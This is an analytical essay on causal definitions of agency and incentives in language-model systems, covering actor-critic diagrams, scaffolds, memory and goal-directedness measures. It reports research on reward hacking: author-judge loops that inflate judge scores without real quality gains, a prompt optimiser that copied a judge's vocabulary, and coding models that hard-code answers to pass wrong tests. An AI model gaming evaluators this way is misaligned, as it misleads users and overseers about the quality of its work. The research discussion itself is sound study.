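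Although the actor follows the critic's predictions, no arrow runs from them to the action. In this model, the critic influences the action through the actor's decision rule, which adapts to the critic's rule. An ordinary influence diagram can't show this because it has no arrows between mechanisms such as these rules.

Treating only the actor as an agent doesn't reveal an incentive to manipulate the state. The push affects the state and the reward, but neither of them affects $Y$, which depends only on the push and the critic's predictions. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) likewise says that, under the single-agent criterion, neither the actor nor the critic seems to have an incentive to manipulate the state.

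This mistake is harder to notice than a missing arrow. *Agent Incentives* gives examples in which two diagrams assign identical probabilities to everything under every policy but imply different incentives, because only one of them has the causal arrows right. Christiano's example has correct arrows but wrong labels, so checking the arrows wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Two agents and no verdict

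The experimental procedure for discovering agents does reveal the division between actor and critic. Oiling the shelf changes the critic's rule even when the experimenter holds every other mechanism fixed, but it changes the actor's rule only if the critic's changes too. Each part responds to its own utility for its own sake, and no terminal edge connects one part's utility to the other's decision, so the procedure returns a game graph with two agents.

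That graph is correct, but the analyst can't use it to determine whether there is an incentive to influence the block, because the definition of an instrumental control incentive covers only one agent making one decision. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this would require a new concept for several agents, which should capture the influence that the actor and critic exert jointly.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* also calls this an important next step. It suggests asking whether a particular player has an incentive regarding some variable in any outcome where every player acts rationally. But this question is about one player at a time. Unless the new concept counts effects that pass through another player's decision rule, the answer could be "no" for both the actor and the critic, which would bring back Christiano's problem.

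Another difficulty is that the single-agent definition refers to optimal policies, and with two agents the best policy for each depends on the other's. Suppose the shelf is the original, unoiled one, and the critic predicts 2 for a gentle push and 0 for a hard one. The actor pushes gently and gets the predicted 2. The critic's utility is at its maximum, because $W$ only measures its accuracy about the action taken. Neither can do better by changing only its own rule, although a hard push would have earned 5. The same two utilities are therefore compatible with a pair that gets the block to the back of the shelf and a pair that never does. A definition of joint incentives would have to specify which of these pairs it describes.

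### One coarser agent

The other repair is to leave out the critic's predictions and both utilities, and draw a single agent whose utility is the reward:

action → state → reward

The state is now on the chain from decision to utility, so under this diagram the agent can have an incentive to influence it. With the numbers for the unoiled shelf, the optimal hard push earns 5, but it would have earned 2 if the block had ended up where a gentle push leaves it, so the agent does have the incentive in this example, as intuition suggests.

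Kenton and colleagues describe the coarser graph as accurate but less detailed. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that they gave no argument for this, and supply one. They require the coarse model to agree with the detailed one about the results of interventions. Let $\tau$ translate values of the detailed variables $V$ into values of the coarse variables $V^*$, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on mechanisms in the same way. Then for every intervention $\tilde y$ that has a translation,

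$$P(\tau(V) \mid \text{do}(\tilde y)) = P^*(V^* \mid \text{do}(\omega(\tilde y))).$$

An analyst can intervene in the detailed model and translate the result into the coarse model's terms, or translate the intervention and apply it to the coarse model. Both methods should give the same answer. If somebody oils the shelf, for example, both models predict a switch to a gentle push. In the detailed model, the critic relearns and the actor changes its push, while in the coarse model a single reward-maximising agent makes the change. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarse graph of the one-step actor-critic system meets this condition, and that its one agent maximises reward.

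The result depends on what the critic learns. Here, it predicts the reward for the different actions the actor might take. If it were accurate only about the action taken, the two models could disagree, because the actor and critic could get stuck with the gentle push on the unoiled shelf, while the single agent in the coarse model would always push hard.

The coarse graph also doesn't include the critic, so answering questions about the critic, such as what happens if developers replace it, still requires the two-agent graph.

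One commenter on the Alignment Forum post by Kenton and colleagues reached a similar view after trying to model the one-step actor-critic algorithm from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. The commenter concluded that it was best to treat the system as a single agent. In that model, the action is still a decision, and the critic and the actor's adjustable parameters are both part of the mechanism that produces it. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what the critic wants. This description seems natural when the critic exists only to guide one actor, but that doesn't by itself show that the merged model makes the right predictions.

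In the same thread, Kenton wrote that he expected the presence of agency to survive coarse-graining, but not the exact number of agents, though he had no results on this yet. If he is right, the number of agents in a system depends on which variables we choose to describe it.

That doesn't make every merger acceptable. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed no change. When each country adopted the median vote, treating it as one agent reduced the error by 88.6%. When each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the error was 9.3% higher than the baseline's. The citizens were the same kind in both cases, so whether a group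 behaves like one agent depends on how it combines its members' choices. In a language-model system, the scaffold does much of that combining.

They also prove a limit on mergers. If the mechanisms being merged into a decision never respond to changes in any other mechanism, and the coarse model keeps every distinction in what the decision depends on, then the merged decision can be an agent only in the trivial sense that anything with constant utility counts as one. This limit doesn't apply to the robot, because its parts do respond to changes in other mechanisms.

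### When one call writes and another grades

Suppose a coding agent's scaffold uses one call to write a bug fix and another to score it. The scaffold could pass the score and comments back for a revision, or collect several fixes and keep the one with the highest score. The generating call corresponds to the actor and the evaluating call to the critic. The reward is what the user cares about, presumably whether the bug is gone.

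Single-call diagrams can mislead here too. If the generating call's utility is the score, no causal path leads from the fix through the user's satisfaction to the score. If the evaluating call's utility is how accurately it scores a given fix, the score can't change how satisfied the user would be with that fix. Neither call appears to have an incentive to influence the user's satisfaction, although the developers built the loop to improve it.

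The analogy isn't exact, because when the scaffold passes comments back, they enter the next prompt and create an ordinary arrow from the evaluation to the next fix. If the evaluating call's utility also includes its accuracy about later fixes, a chain runs from its comments through the next fix and the user's satisfaction to that accuracy. According to the diagram, the evaluating call can then have an incentive to influence what the user gets, perhaps by requesting fixes that are easy to grade.

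A bigger difference is that the critic learns from actual rewards, while an evaluating call may never receive any information about what the user thought. If users start to care about something new, the evaluator's scores won't reflect this until a developer intervenes. In that case, the argument for treating the pair as one agent that maximises the real reward fails. If the pair is one agent at all, its utility is more likely to be the evaluator's score.

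Developers can do some of the critic's learning by hand, with mixed success. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that developers tuned on 15 directories of code until it exactly matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the match rate was only 51.9%.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, separates systems that adapt to a fixed evaluator from systems in which the evaluator changes too. He argues that a system can adapt without updates to the model's weights, because improvements and shortcuts can accumulate in prompts, memory or the settings of a selection procedure. In one production system, an automatic change to a prompt raised the pass rate on a judge's test of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. The new prompt used the judge's preferred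 vocabulary. A separate optimiser had written the prompt, so an analyst who examined only the generating and evaluating calls would have left out the component that found this shortcut.

### Essays that impress only the judge

In-context reward hacking occurs when a system's outputs get better scores while their real quality stalls or falls, without any change to the model's weights. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early controlled demonstration using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now well out of date.

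The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One call to a model acted as the judge, scoring each essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and another call to the same model acted as the author and rewrote it. Each essay went through five rounds. The experimenters varied whether each role saw one or three earlier rounds, which gave four settings and 92 sequences of essays per model. They hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities to score the essays using the same rubric. Three annotators graded each essay, and no annotator saw more than one essay from the same sequence.

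With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewritten ones much higher than the annotators did. In the last round, the annotators' scores fell while the judge's levelled off. Both sets of scores kept rising on only one part of the rubric, grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap between the judge's and annotators' scores was smaller, and the annotators' scores rose for the later essays.

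These results support the claim that the loop as a whole, through repeated rounds of writing and judging, can raise the score without a matching rise in quality. It is less clear which call was responsible. Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge share blind spots, so the essays drift towards text that both misjudge. But they also had the same model score each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and those scores stayed close to the annotators'. If the essays alone had inflated the scores, this offline judge's scores should have been inflated too. The inflation therefore seems to depend on what the judge had already seen.

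Seeing more history can't fully explain the gap either. The gap appeared when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and grew when both saw three instead of one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Shared history may matter, as the experimenters argue, but with 23 essays in each setting, a real gap could have gone undetected.

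A printed example shows how unsteady the judge's scores could be. The judge suggested that an essay about leading a school choral speaking team should explore how the experience had shaped the writer. The author added two fairly generic sentences about this at the end, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the author changed nothing, but the judge lowered the score for depth to 8 and the score for detail from 9 to 7.

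The experiment didn't test whether the author call would adapt to a different goal. To test this, someone could change what the judge rewards, give the loop the new rubric, and see whether the essays change. They could then replace the scores with random numbers to see whether the author call was responding to the scores or just following the written suggestions.

Other evidence suggests that scores can affect a generating call even without an evaluating call. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) gave five open-weight models scored examples, ordered from worst to best, and measured how the models' output probabilities shifted. The shifts correlated with the scores, and the correlation stayed stable as the number of examples grew. The result shows that a fixed model can use scores to change its outputs, but the goal of scoring highly came from the prompts, which each ended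 with an instruction to produce something that would score higher.

### Code that follows a wrong test

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop whose evaluator was a set of software tests. A model wrote a program, received the result of one failed test, and revised the program, for up to eight rounds. To make some of the feedback wrong, the experimenters swapped the expected answers of two visible tests for each problem. The other visible tests remained correct, as did the hidden tests that measured whether the program worked.

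The experiment used 184 problems and six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model's success rate on the hidden tests fell over the rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it kept improving on the original problems, which had correct tests. GPT-5 often changed its program to satisfy a wrong test, then undid the change when a correct result came back.

A model that rewrites a correct program to pass a wrong test might be treating the test as a goal, or it might believe the test is correct. Coders sometimes learn from a failed test that they have misunderstood the problem. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 categorize the harmful changes, after checking that it agreed with their own labels on 47 of 50 examples. For most models, the largest category was "semantic drifting", in which the new program solved a different problem from the one stated. This is consistent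 with a model taking the wrong test as information about the task. Hard-coding an answer for one particular input is stronger evidence that the model was aiming to pass the visible test, since it does nothing to solve the general problem, but it was relatively rare in most models.

Training changed this considerably for Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model:

| Version of Qwen3 8B | Hard-coded answers | All hacking errors |
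| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the experimenters' training | 73 | 229 |
| After training on coding problems | 435 | 855 |
| After training that included wrong tests | 15 | 85 |

Training rewarded programs for passing the hidden tests, and following the feedback was usually a good way to do that. Most of the increase can't be explained by the more capable model having more correct programs to spoil, because its success rate on the unaltered problems rose only from 47.4% to 56.9%. Adding wrong tests to the training data reduced the errors by about 90%, but the model then did slightly worse on a separate coding benchmark, apparently because it had become more reluctant to act on feedback.

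This tells us more about the generating call than the essay experiment does. The tests were a fixed program that couldn't learn or respond to the model, and the format of the loop stayed the same, so the differences in the table come from changes to the model's weights. The loop supplied the misleading feedback, and the weights determined how readily the model followed it. The table doesn't show whether passing the visible tests was itself the model's goal. An experimenter could check by telling the model that nothing will depend on the visible tests and making that true across many tasks. If the model kept hard-coding answers to those tests, that would suggest its utility is the test result, and that it wasn't just misled by bad feedback.

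## Is the language model alone a decision-maker?

Further training changed how often Qwen3 8B hard-coded answers to visible tests. Developers normally leave a deployed model's weights unchanged until the next version, though, so a given input always produces the same distribution over outputs. Kenton and colleagues, writing about reinforcement learning programs, hold that a learned policy that is no longer being trained is generally not an agent, but that the policy and its training process together are one. If the same is true of language models, an agent boundary drawn around the weights alone contains nothing that has an incentive.

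### The thermostat and its designer

A thermostat turns a heater on when the room is cold. If somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. The thermostat's rule doesn't change when the heater's effect changes, so it isn't an agent by this definition, even if it had kept the room at exactly 20 degrees for years.

The engineer who designed the thermostat would have reversed the rule if she had known what the heater would do. The thermostat and its design process together adapt, so the combination counts as an agent. Similarly, a program that learned to walk right to reach some cheese will keep walking right if the cheese moves after training ends, but another round of training would make it change direction.

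Everitt took the same view in the comments under the Alignment Forum post by Kenton and colleagues, replying to Carey's question about spinal reflexes. He argued that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from the engineer. He contrasted these cases with "proper agents", which are agents in their own right. People qualify because they can adjust to a new environment without evolving again, but he thought an ant probably doesn't quite qualify.

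If the analysis includes the creation process, an analyst can test whether a frozen policy aims at some outcome by asking whether training would have produced a different policy if its actions had affected that outcome differently. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, so this is often the right question. But the answer describes how the policy was created, and a frozen policy won't change if its actions later start to have different effects, just as a heating system won't adapt if somebody rewires the heater after the engineer has retired.

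### Three ways to inform a model

The definition is easy to apply to people partly because an experimenter can tell them that their actions now have different effects. A language model can also receive such a message, unlike a thermostat, which has no input for it.

Suppose a coding agent often has to change a program's settings. The developers move the settings to a new file and leave the old one in place, where it no longer does anything. An edit to the old file used to work and now has no effect. The model could find out about this in three ways:

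- *Retraining.* The developers train the model further on tasks where only edits to the new file earn reward.
- *A statement in the prompt.* They add a line to the standing instructions explaining that the program reads only the new file.
- *Observation during the run.* Nobody tells the model anything. It edits the old file, the tests fail exactly as before, and a later call looks for the place where the program loads its settings and then edits the new file.

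Whether the model has adapted depends on where the experimenter looks. For a model capable enough to use the information each time, the results would be:

| How the model finds out | Weights | First edit of a run | Last edit of a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | Changed | New file | New file |
| Statement in the prompt | Unchanged | New file | New file |
| Observation during the run | Unchanged | Old file | New file |

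An experimenter who compares weights will find adaptation only after retraining. If the experimenter instead records the first edit of each run, adaptation also shows up after the statement in the prompt, and if they record the last edit, it shows up in every case. In the bottom row, the next run starts with the same mistake unless the scaffold has stored a note about it.

A statement in the prompt also affects the model's edits whether or not it is true. If the developers add the line without moving the settings, the model edits the wrong file. If they move the settings but forget the line, its first edit is also wrong. The model responds to the text, and the developers keep the text accurate. Test results change with the program without the developers updating them, so adapting to test results is better evidence that the model, without the developers' help, is tracking what its edits do.

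There is good evidence that a frozen model's choices can depend heavily on a single item in its prompt. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) had models pick one of six actions, such as choosing option A, vetoing or deferring. With the decisive item in the prompt, Qwen2.5-32B picked the expected action 99.8% of the time. When Jia removed that item but kept the surrounding context, the rate fell to 3.7%. Each trial scored one action, so the agent boundary effectively enclosed a single model call.

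In a further experiment, the decisive item came from a different event, and gpt-5.4-mini followed it anyway in 95.8% of cases. But in that experiment the item contained the code for an action, so the model could get the expected answer by copying. A thermostat with a dial would do as well. To test for agency in the sense of *Discovering Agents*, the prompt has to describe what the actions do and leave the model to work out which one to take. "The program reads only the new file" is a test of this kind, and "edit the new file" isn't. (Jia makes no claim that the models are agents.)

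### Has the decision rule changed?

Write $f$ for the frozen model, $c$ for a bug report with its code, and $n$ for the line about the settings file. The model's output depends on both inputs, as $f(c, n)$. If the line stays the same, the model has a rule for handling bug reports,

$$g_n(c) = f(c, n).$$

Changing the line changes $g_n$ but not $f$. The model therefore adapts if its decision rule is $g_n$, but not if the rule is $f$.

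A similar difficulty underlies the forum reader's objection that one event can lead a capable agent to switch policy. The reader meant people as well as programs, and added that anyone dealing with such an agent should allow for this. Doing so means drawing an arrow from the event to the agent's decision rule. But a mechanised causal graph does not allow an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism, and Algorithm 1 returns an error if the graph contains one.

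The failed test in the coding example is an event of this sort. It happens once, in one run, and changes which file the model edits for the rest of that run. In the mouse example, timing separated the two kinds of change because the mouse learned only between rounds. By contrast, a frozen model without stored memory can't learn between runs, so all of its adaptation happens within a run. A line that appears in a single prompt has the same effect on that call as a line that has appeared in every prompt for a year.

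A defender of the distinction can reply that the full function $f$ from context to output never changed. A decision rule maps what the decision-maker observes to what it does, and the line in the prompt and the failed test are both observations. The function already determined how the model would respond to a failed test before any test failed. On this view, the decision rule is $f$, only retraining can change it, and the frozen model isn't an agent. Everitt's suggestion that the division between variables arises naturally when a situation repeats also supports this view, because a frozen model carries nothing forward from one run to the next.

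This reply also applies to people. If a woman's input is everything she has ever seen and heard, the function from that input to her behaviour needn't change when a friend tells her that the shop has moved. Kenton and colleagues still count humans as agents, because humans adapt when suitably informed. An analyst who agrees needs some reason to treat a model differently when it responds to the same sentence in the same way. The news physically changes the woman's brain and doesn't change the model's weights, but the definition is about behaviour, so it shouldn't matter where the news is stored.

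MacDermott and colleagues show that the problem also arises without language. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse sees which side the cheese is on before it moves. The algorithms from *Discovering Agents* find no agent if the analyst draws this as an ordinary causal graph, but they find one if she labels some of the variables as mechanisms, even though the causal model is essentially the same.

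The analyst therefore has to decide before the experiment which inputs count as information about how things work, and stick to that decision. Treating the line about the settings file as such information seems more useful than treating it as another observation, because it lets her predict what a deployed model will do when it learns that its actions have new effects. If she counts only changes to the weights, she can't analyze adaptation until the next round of training.

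### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the labels by scoring behaviour in an ordinary causal diagram. The analyst proposes a utility function. For every level of success that is achievable, she finds the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies are predictions of how a system would behave if it pursued that utility with more or less skill. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares the best of these predictions with random guessing:

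$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_{D} \left( \log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|} \right) \right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $D$ ranges over its decisions, $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes at each decision, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

For example, suppose the coding agent works on many projects. Half of them use the old settings file and half use the new one, and the prompt identifies the file in use. The utility is 1 if the edit takes effect and 0 otherwise. A model edits the right file 90% of the time. The best prediction is a policy that also picks the right file with probability 0.9, so the score is

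$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 - \ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.37.$$

A model that always edits the right file scores the maximum of 0.69. A script that always edits the old file, regardless of the prompt, is right half the time and scores 0. The measure therefore rewards using the line in the prompt, and the analyst doesn't have to decide whether that line is an observation or a mechanism.

But the scores depend on which projects are in the record:

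| What makes the edits | Half of projects use each file | All use the old file | All use the new file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model that always edits the right file | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Model that is right 90% of the time | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Script that always edits the old file | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If every project in the record uses the old file, the script looks as goal-directed as a perfect model. It also looks that way if every project uses the new file and all the script's edits fail, because the measure gives the same score for reliably missing a goal as for reliably reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying by a sign would correct this. The analyst can distinguish the script from the model only if the right file varies across the record, and so still has to vary the world as Kenton and colleagues recommend.

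In the published experiments on MEG, the decision-maker was a fixed policy acting over a whole episode in a small grid with a cliff, and none of the policies were language models. For a language model, MacDermott and colleagues warn against using the output text as the target. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. A score for one call is therefore informative only if the utility depends on something the text causes, such as whether an edit takes effect.

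### Goal-directedness and capability

A low MEG score could mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it isn't very good at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how far a model uses the capabilities it has. Let $r$ be the model's average result on a task, $r_0$ the average from acting at random, and $r_{\max}$ the best average that any policy with the model's level of capability could reach. The model's goal-directedness on the task is

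$$\text{GD} = \frac{r - r_0}{r_{\max} - r_0}.$$

The tasks involve three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. With five blocks, two picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose a separate test shows that a model could average 17 cm with its most careful measuring. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. If they averaged 17 cm, it would score 1, even though a perfect builder would average 17.5 cm.

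There were four tasks:

- *Information gathering:* build the tallest possible two-block tower, using the noisy measurements.
- *Cognitive effort:* given the heights, work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- *Plan and execute:* also build the two towers, in an environment that sometimes replaces an action with a random one or inserts a passage from Wikipedia.
- *Combined:* do all of this without being given the heights.

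Everitt and colleagues tested each component skill separately and used simulations to estimate how well a model would do if it used those skills fully. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, repeating each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

Most of the models weren't fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but the gap was too small to be certain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and longer prompts didn't explain the decline. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

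The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it still did much worse than its measuring skill would allow.

All of these models are now several generations old. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's responses, which made them hard to evaluate.

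The decision-maker in this experiment was the model over a whole run, since the score depends on the towers that exist after many calls. Everitt and colleagues describe the models as "non-scaffolded", although a thin layer of software passed actions and results back and forth. They scored the models only on the goal given in the prompt. But developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, and a model that measures each block once might be pursuing that goal efficiently.

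Varying how noisy the ruler is would help distinguish a model that weakly pursues tall towers from one that strongly pursues something else. One measurement per block is enough with an exact ruler, while a very noisy ruler makes it worth taking many. A model that took more measurements only when they improved the tower would be adapting to the effects of its actions, even if it always stopped a little early. Experimenters testing for this should allow for early stopping, because a model that stops measuring too soon may never detect that the ruler has changed.

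### A frozen model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square through grids of different sizes, some open and some full of walls. At every step the model saw the whole grid and chose one move. This setup removes memory as a factor and treats each move as a response to the current grid, so the agent boundary is close to a single model call. However, they measured success against the shortest path to the goal, which takes a whole run.

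The model made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Its performance didn't change significantly when the experimenters rotated or reflected a grid or swapped the start and the goal, so it hadn't just learned to favour one direction.

Some of the mistakes might have come from misreading the grid. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The better type of probe identified about 70% to 76% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal for the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one, so they may have been sensible moves based on a mistaken map. Some of that overlap is probably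 due to chance, since there are only four possible moves and two are often equally good.

The true grid, at about 87%, still predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction, which reduces a blurred internal map to one position for the goal and one for the model. When they altered the activations directly, the model's choice of move changed only if they altered every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. So it is unclear whether the model uses the map that the probes recover.

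Another of their experiments comes closer to testing adaptation. In one set of grids, the model had to collect a key to open a locked door that blocked the way to the goal. Another set had a key but no door, so collecting the key achieved nothing. The model had the same weights in both sets and could see whether there was a door. It collected the key in every run with a door and in 17% of the runs without one.

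Most of the model's key-collecting therefore depended on whether the key was useful. The remaining 17% looks more like a habit, which Arghal and colleagues suspect comes from training text where keys usually mean progress, as in games. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the drop from 100% to 17% is evidence that a frozen model can adapt when the change is visible in its prompt. It isn't conclusive, because the model could have learned in training to fetch a key whenever it sees a door, and a rule like that is as fixed as the thermostat's. An experimenter could test this by explaining in the prompt that keys now lock open doors, a situation the model is unlikely to have seen before, and checking whether it starts to avoid keys.

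## When do memory, tools and repeated calls act as one decision-maker?

A frozen model can adapt to a new fact only if something puts that fact into its prompt. If the scaffold adds the stored results of earlier calls to the prompt, the model and its memory can together respond to changes that nobody announced. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues show how this kind of response turns a series of separate choices into one decision rule.

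### From repeated choices to one rule

Their example is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward each time. In round 1 the program picks arm $X^1$ and gets reward $U^1$. In round 2 it picks $X^2$ and gets $U^2$. Each variable has a mechanism, written with a tilde. $\tilde X^1$ and $\tilde X^2$ are the program's rules for picking an arm in each round, and $\tilde U^1$ and $\tilde U^2$ determine how much reward each arm gives.

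Because the program learns from round 1, arrows run from the events $X^1$ and $U^1$ to the rule $\tilde X^2$. A mechanised causal graph doesn't allow arrows from events to rules, so Kenton and colleagues remove them in two steps.

The first step is to marginalise round 1, which means dropping its arm and reward from the graph while keeping any effects that passed through them. The payout rule affected the first reward, and the first reward affected the later choice rule. With the reward gone, a direct arrow takes its place:

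payout rule in round 1 → choice rule in round 2

The second step merges the two rounds, so the two choice rules become a single variable $\tilde X$ and the two payout rules become $\tilde U$. You observe $\tilde X$ by looking at the choice rule in round 2, when the program has had a chance to learn, and you intervene on it by setting the rule in both rounds.

This leaves one choice, one reward, and an arrow from the payout rule to the choice rule. The reward has no further effects and the arrow is terminal, so Algorithm 2 labels the choice as a decision and the reward as a utility.

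The arrow exists only because the program stores information from round 1. Without that memory, nothing in round 1 could affect its later rule, so marginalising the round would leave no arrow, and Algorithm 2 would identify no agent.

The analyst can apply the same two steps to a coding agent that changes its behaviour after a failed test. She marginalises the failed test and draws an arrow from whatever determines the test results to the decision rule. The merged graph loses some detail because it describes only how the agent behaves once it has learned.

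### Two tools that swap places

Suppose a coding agent can look up documentation with tool A, which works 80% of the time, or tool B, which works 30% of the time. The prompt recommends tool A. Later the success rates swap, and nobody tells the agent.

Suppose first that the prompt never changes. The frozen model keeps requesting tool A, and its success rate falls from 80% to 30%.

Now suppose the scaffold logs recent requests and their results and adds the log to each new prompt, while the weights stay the same. For simplicity, assume that the model switches tools whenever the log shows three failures in a row. After the swap, tool A fails 70% of the time, so the model moves to tool B after about six requests on average. It switches back to tool A about once every 155 requests, when tool B happens to fail three times in a row, but it soon returns to tool B.

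| Version | Requests for A before the swap | Requests for A after the swap | Long-run success after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt never changes | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Prompt includes the log | 96% | 4% | 78% |

An experimenter who compares settled behaviour before and after the swap finds a response only in the second version. To check that the agent responds because of what its requests achieve, she could make the scaffold ignore each request and run one of the two tools at random. Every request would then succeed 55% of the time, before and after the swap. The agent would request each tool equally often in both periods, so the response would disappear, as the test for a terminal edge requires.

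The adaptive link from the tools' reliability to the decision rule appears only when the agent boundary includes the memory, which here is the log. If the boundary includes only a single call, the log is an observation, and "switch after three failures" is a fixed rule for responding to it. If the boundary also includes the log, the rule for the next request depends on the log's contents, which depend on how reliable the tools are.

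Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, ran an experiment that comes close to this one. They used a puzzle from developmental psychology, in which a machine lights up when certain objects are on it and the player has to work out the rule. In one condition the rule changed partway through without warning. Three agents used the same main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5:

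- The first received only a description of the task.
- The second also received a map of four stages of investigation, from testing single objects to verifying a hypothesis.
- The third had the map and a set of monitors. One monitor asked a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whether a rule that used to work had stopped working. If the smaller model thought so, the scaffold added a new stage to the map and notified the agent.

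Over 1,085 trials, the map accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy. The monitors helped mainly by detecting the change and keeping the agent from committing to the old rule too early. The main model was the same throughout, so these differences came from the scaffold.

The monitors looked for changes that their designers had anticipated, however, so some of the credit for adapting belongs to the designers, as it does with a thermostat. The scaffolds also gave no reliable benefit when the machine lit up only some of the time, which is closer to the example of the two tools, where a single failure means little. (All the authors list the company Amigo AI as an affiliation, and the paper was still under review in April 2026.)

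### Calls that share a goal

The rounds of a bandit algorithm are easy to treat as one agent because the same program plays every round for the same kind of reward. But the calls in a coding agent's run can have different jobs, so that one might write a plan and another might edit the code.

Algorithm 2 assigns two decisions to the same agent if the same utility shapes both. It treats the planning call and the editing call as one agent if both would change their rules when the user wanted a different bug fixed. If each call responds only to a grade on its own reply, the algorithm treats them as two agents. Whether the calls use the same weights does not affect the result.

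This method sometimes merges separate agents into one. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an assistance game, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe. A robot might, for instance, see a woman take flour out of a cupboard and try to work out whether she wants bread or cake. Both do well if she gets what she wants, so they share a utility, and Algorithm 2 assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues believe the mechanised causal graph for this game is correct and that the error arises when Algorithm 2 converts it.

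They suggest that a condition called sufficient recall, from earlier work by Milch and Koller, might repair the algorithm. To check it for decisions that supposedly belong to one agent, you draw an arrow from one decision rule to another whenever the best choice of the second rule depends on the first. The agent has sufficient recall if these arrows don't form a cycle. You can then work out its best rules one at a time, starting with a rule that doesn't depend on any of the others.

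In the kitchen example, the arrows form a cycle. The robot needs to know how the woman acts on her preferences, because it can learn little from seeing flour unless it knows when she takes flour out. The woman needs to know how the robot reacts to flour before she decides whether to take any out. Taken together, their decisions therefore fail the test for a single agent. The woman's decisions pass the test on their own, and so do the robot's, as long as each remembers what it has already seen and done.

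Kenton and colleagues leave this repair for future work, but the test already gives definite answers for some common scaffolds. Suppose two calls share the goal of fixing a user's program, and the output of each affects whether they succeed:

| What the calls can see | First rule depends on second | Second rule depends on first | Sufficient recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The second call sees everything the first saw and wrote | Yes | No | Yes |
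| The second call sees only a short note from the first | Yes | Yes, if the note omits something important | No, if the note omits something important |
| Neither call sees the other's context | Yes | Yes | No |

When the second call receives the full transcript, it doesn't need the first call's decision rule, because the transcript contains the first call's inputs and actions. A short note is harder to interpret without that rule. If the first call reads a long error report and writes "probably the parser", interpreting the note requires knowing whether the first call tends to write "probably" after a careful check or after a guess.

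Calls that can't access each other's outputs have a coordination problem. Suppose the program has two bugs, and the scaffold starts two calls at the same time and lets each choose a bug to fix. Each call does best by choosing the bug the other doesn't. If the calls have identical prompts and always give the same answer, they will both fix the same bug. A single agent planning for both calls would have assigned them different bugs.

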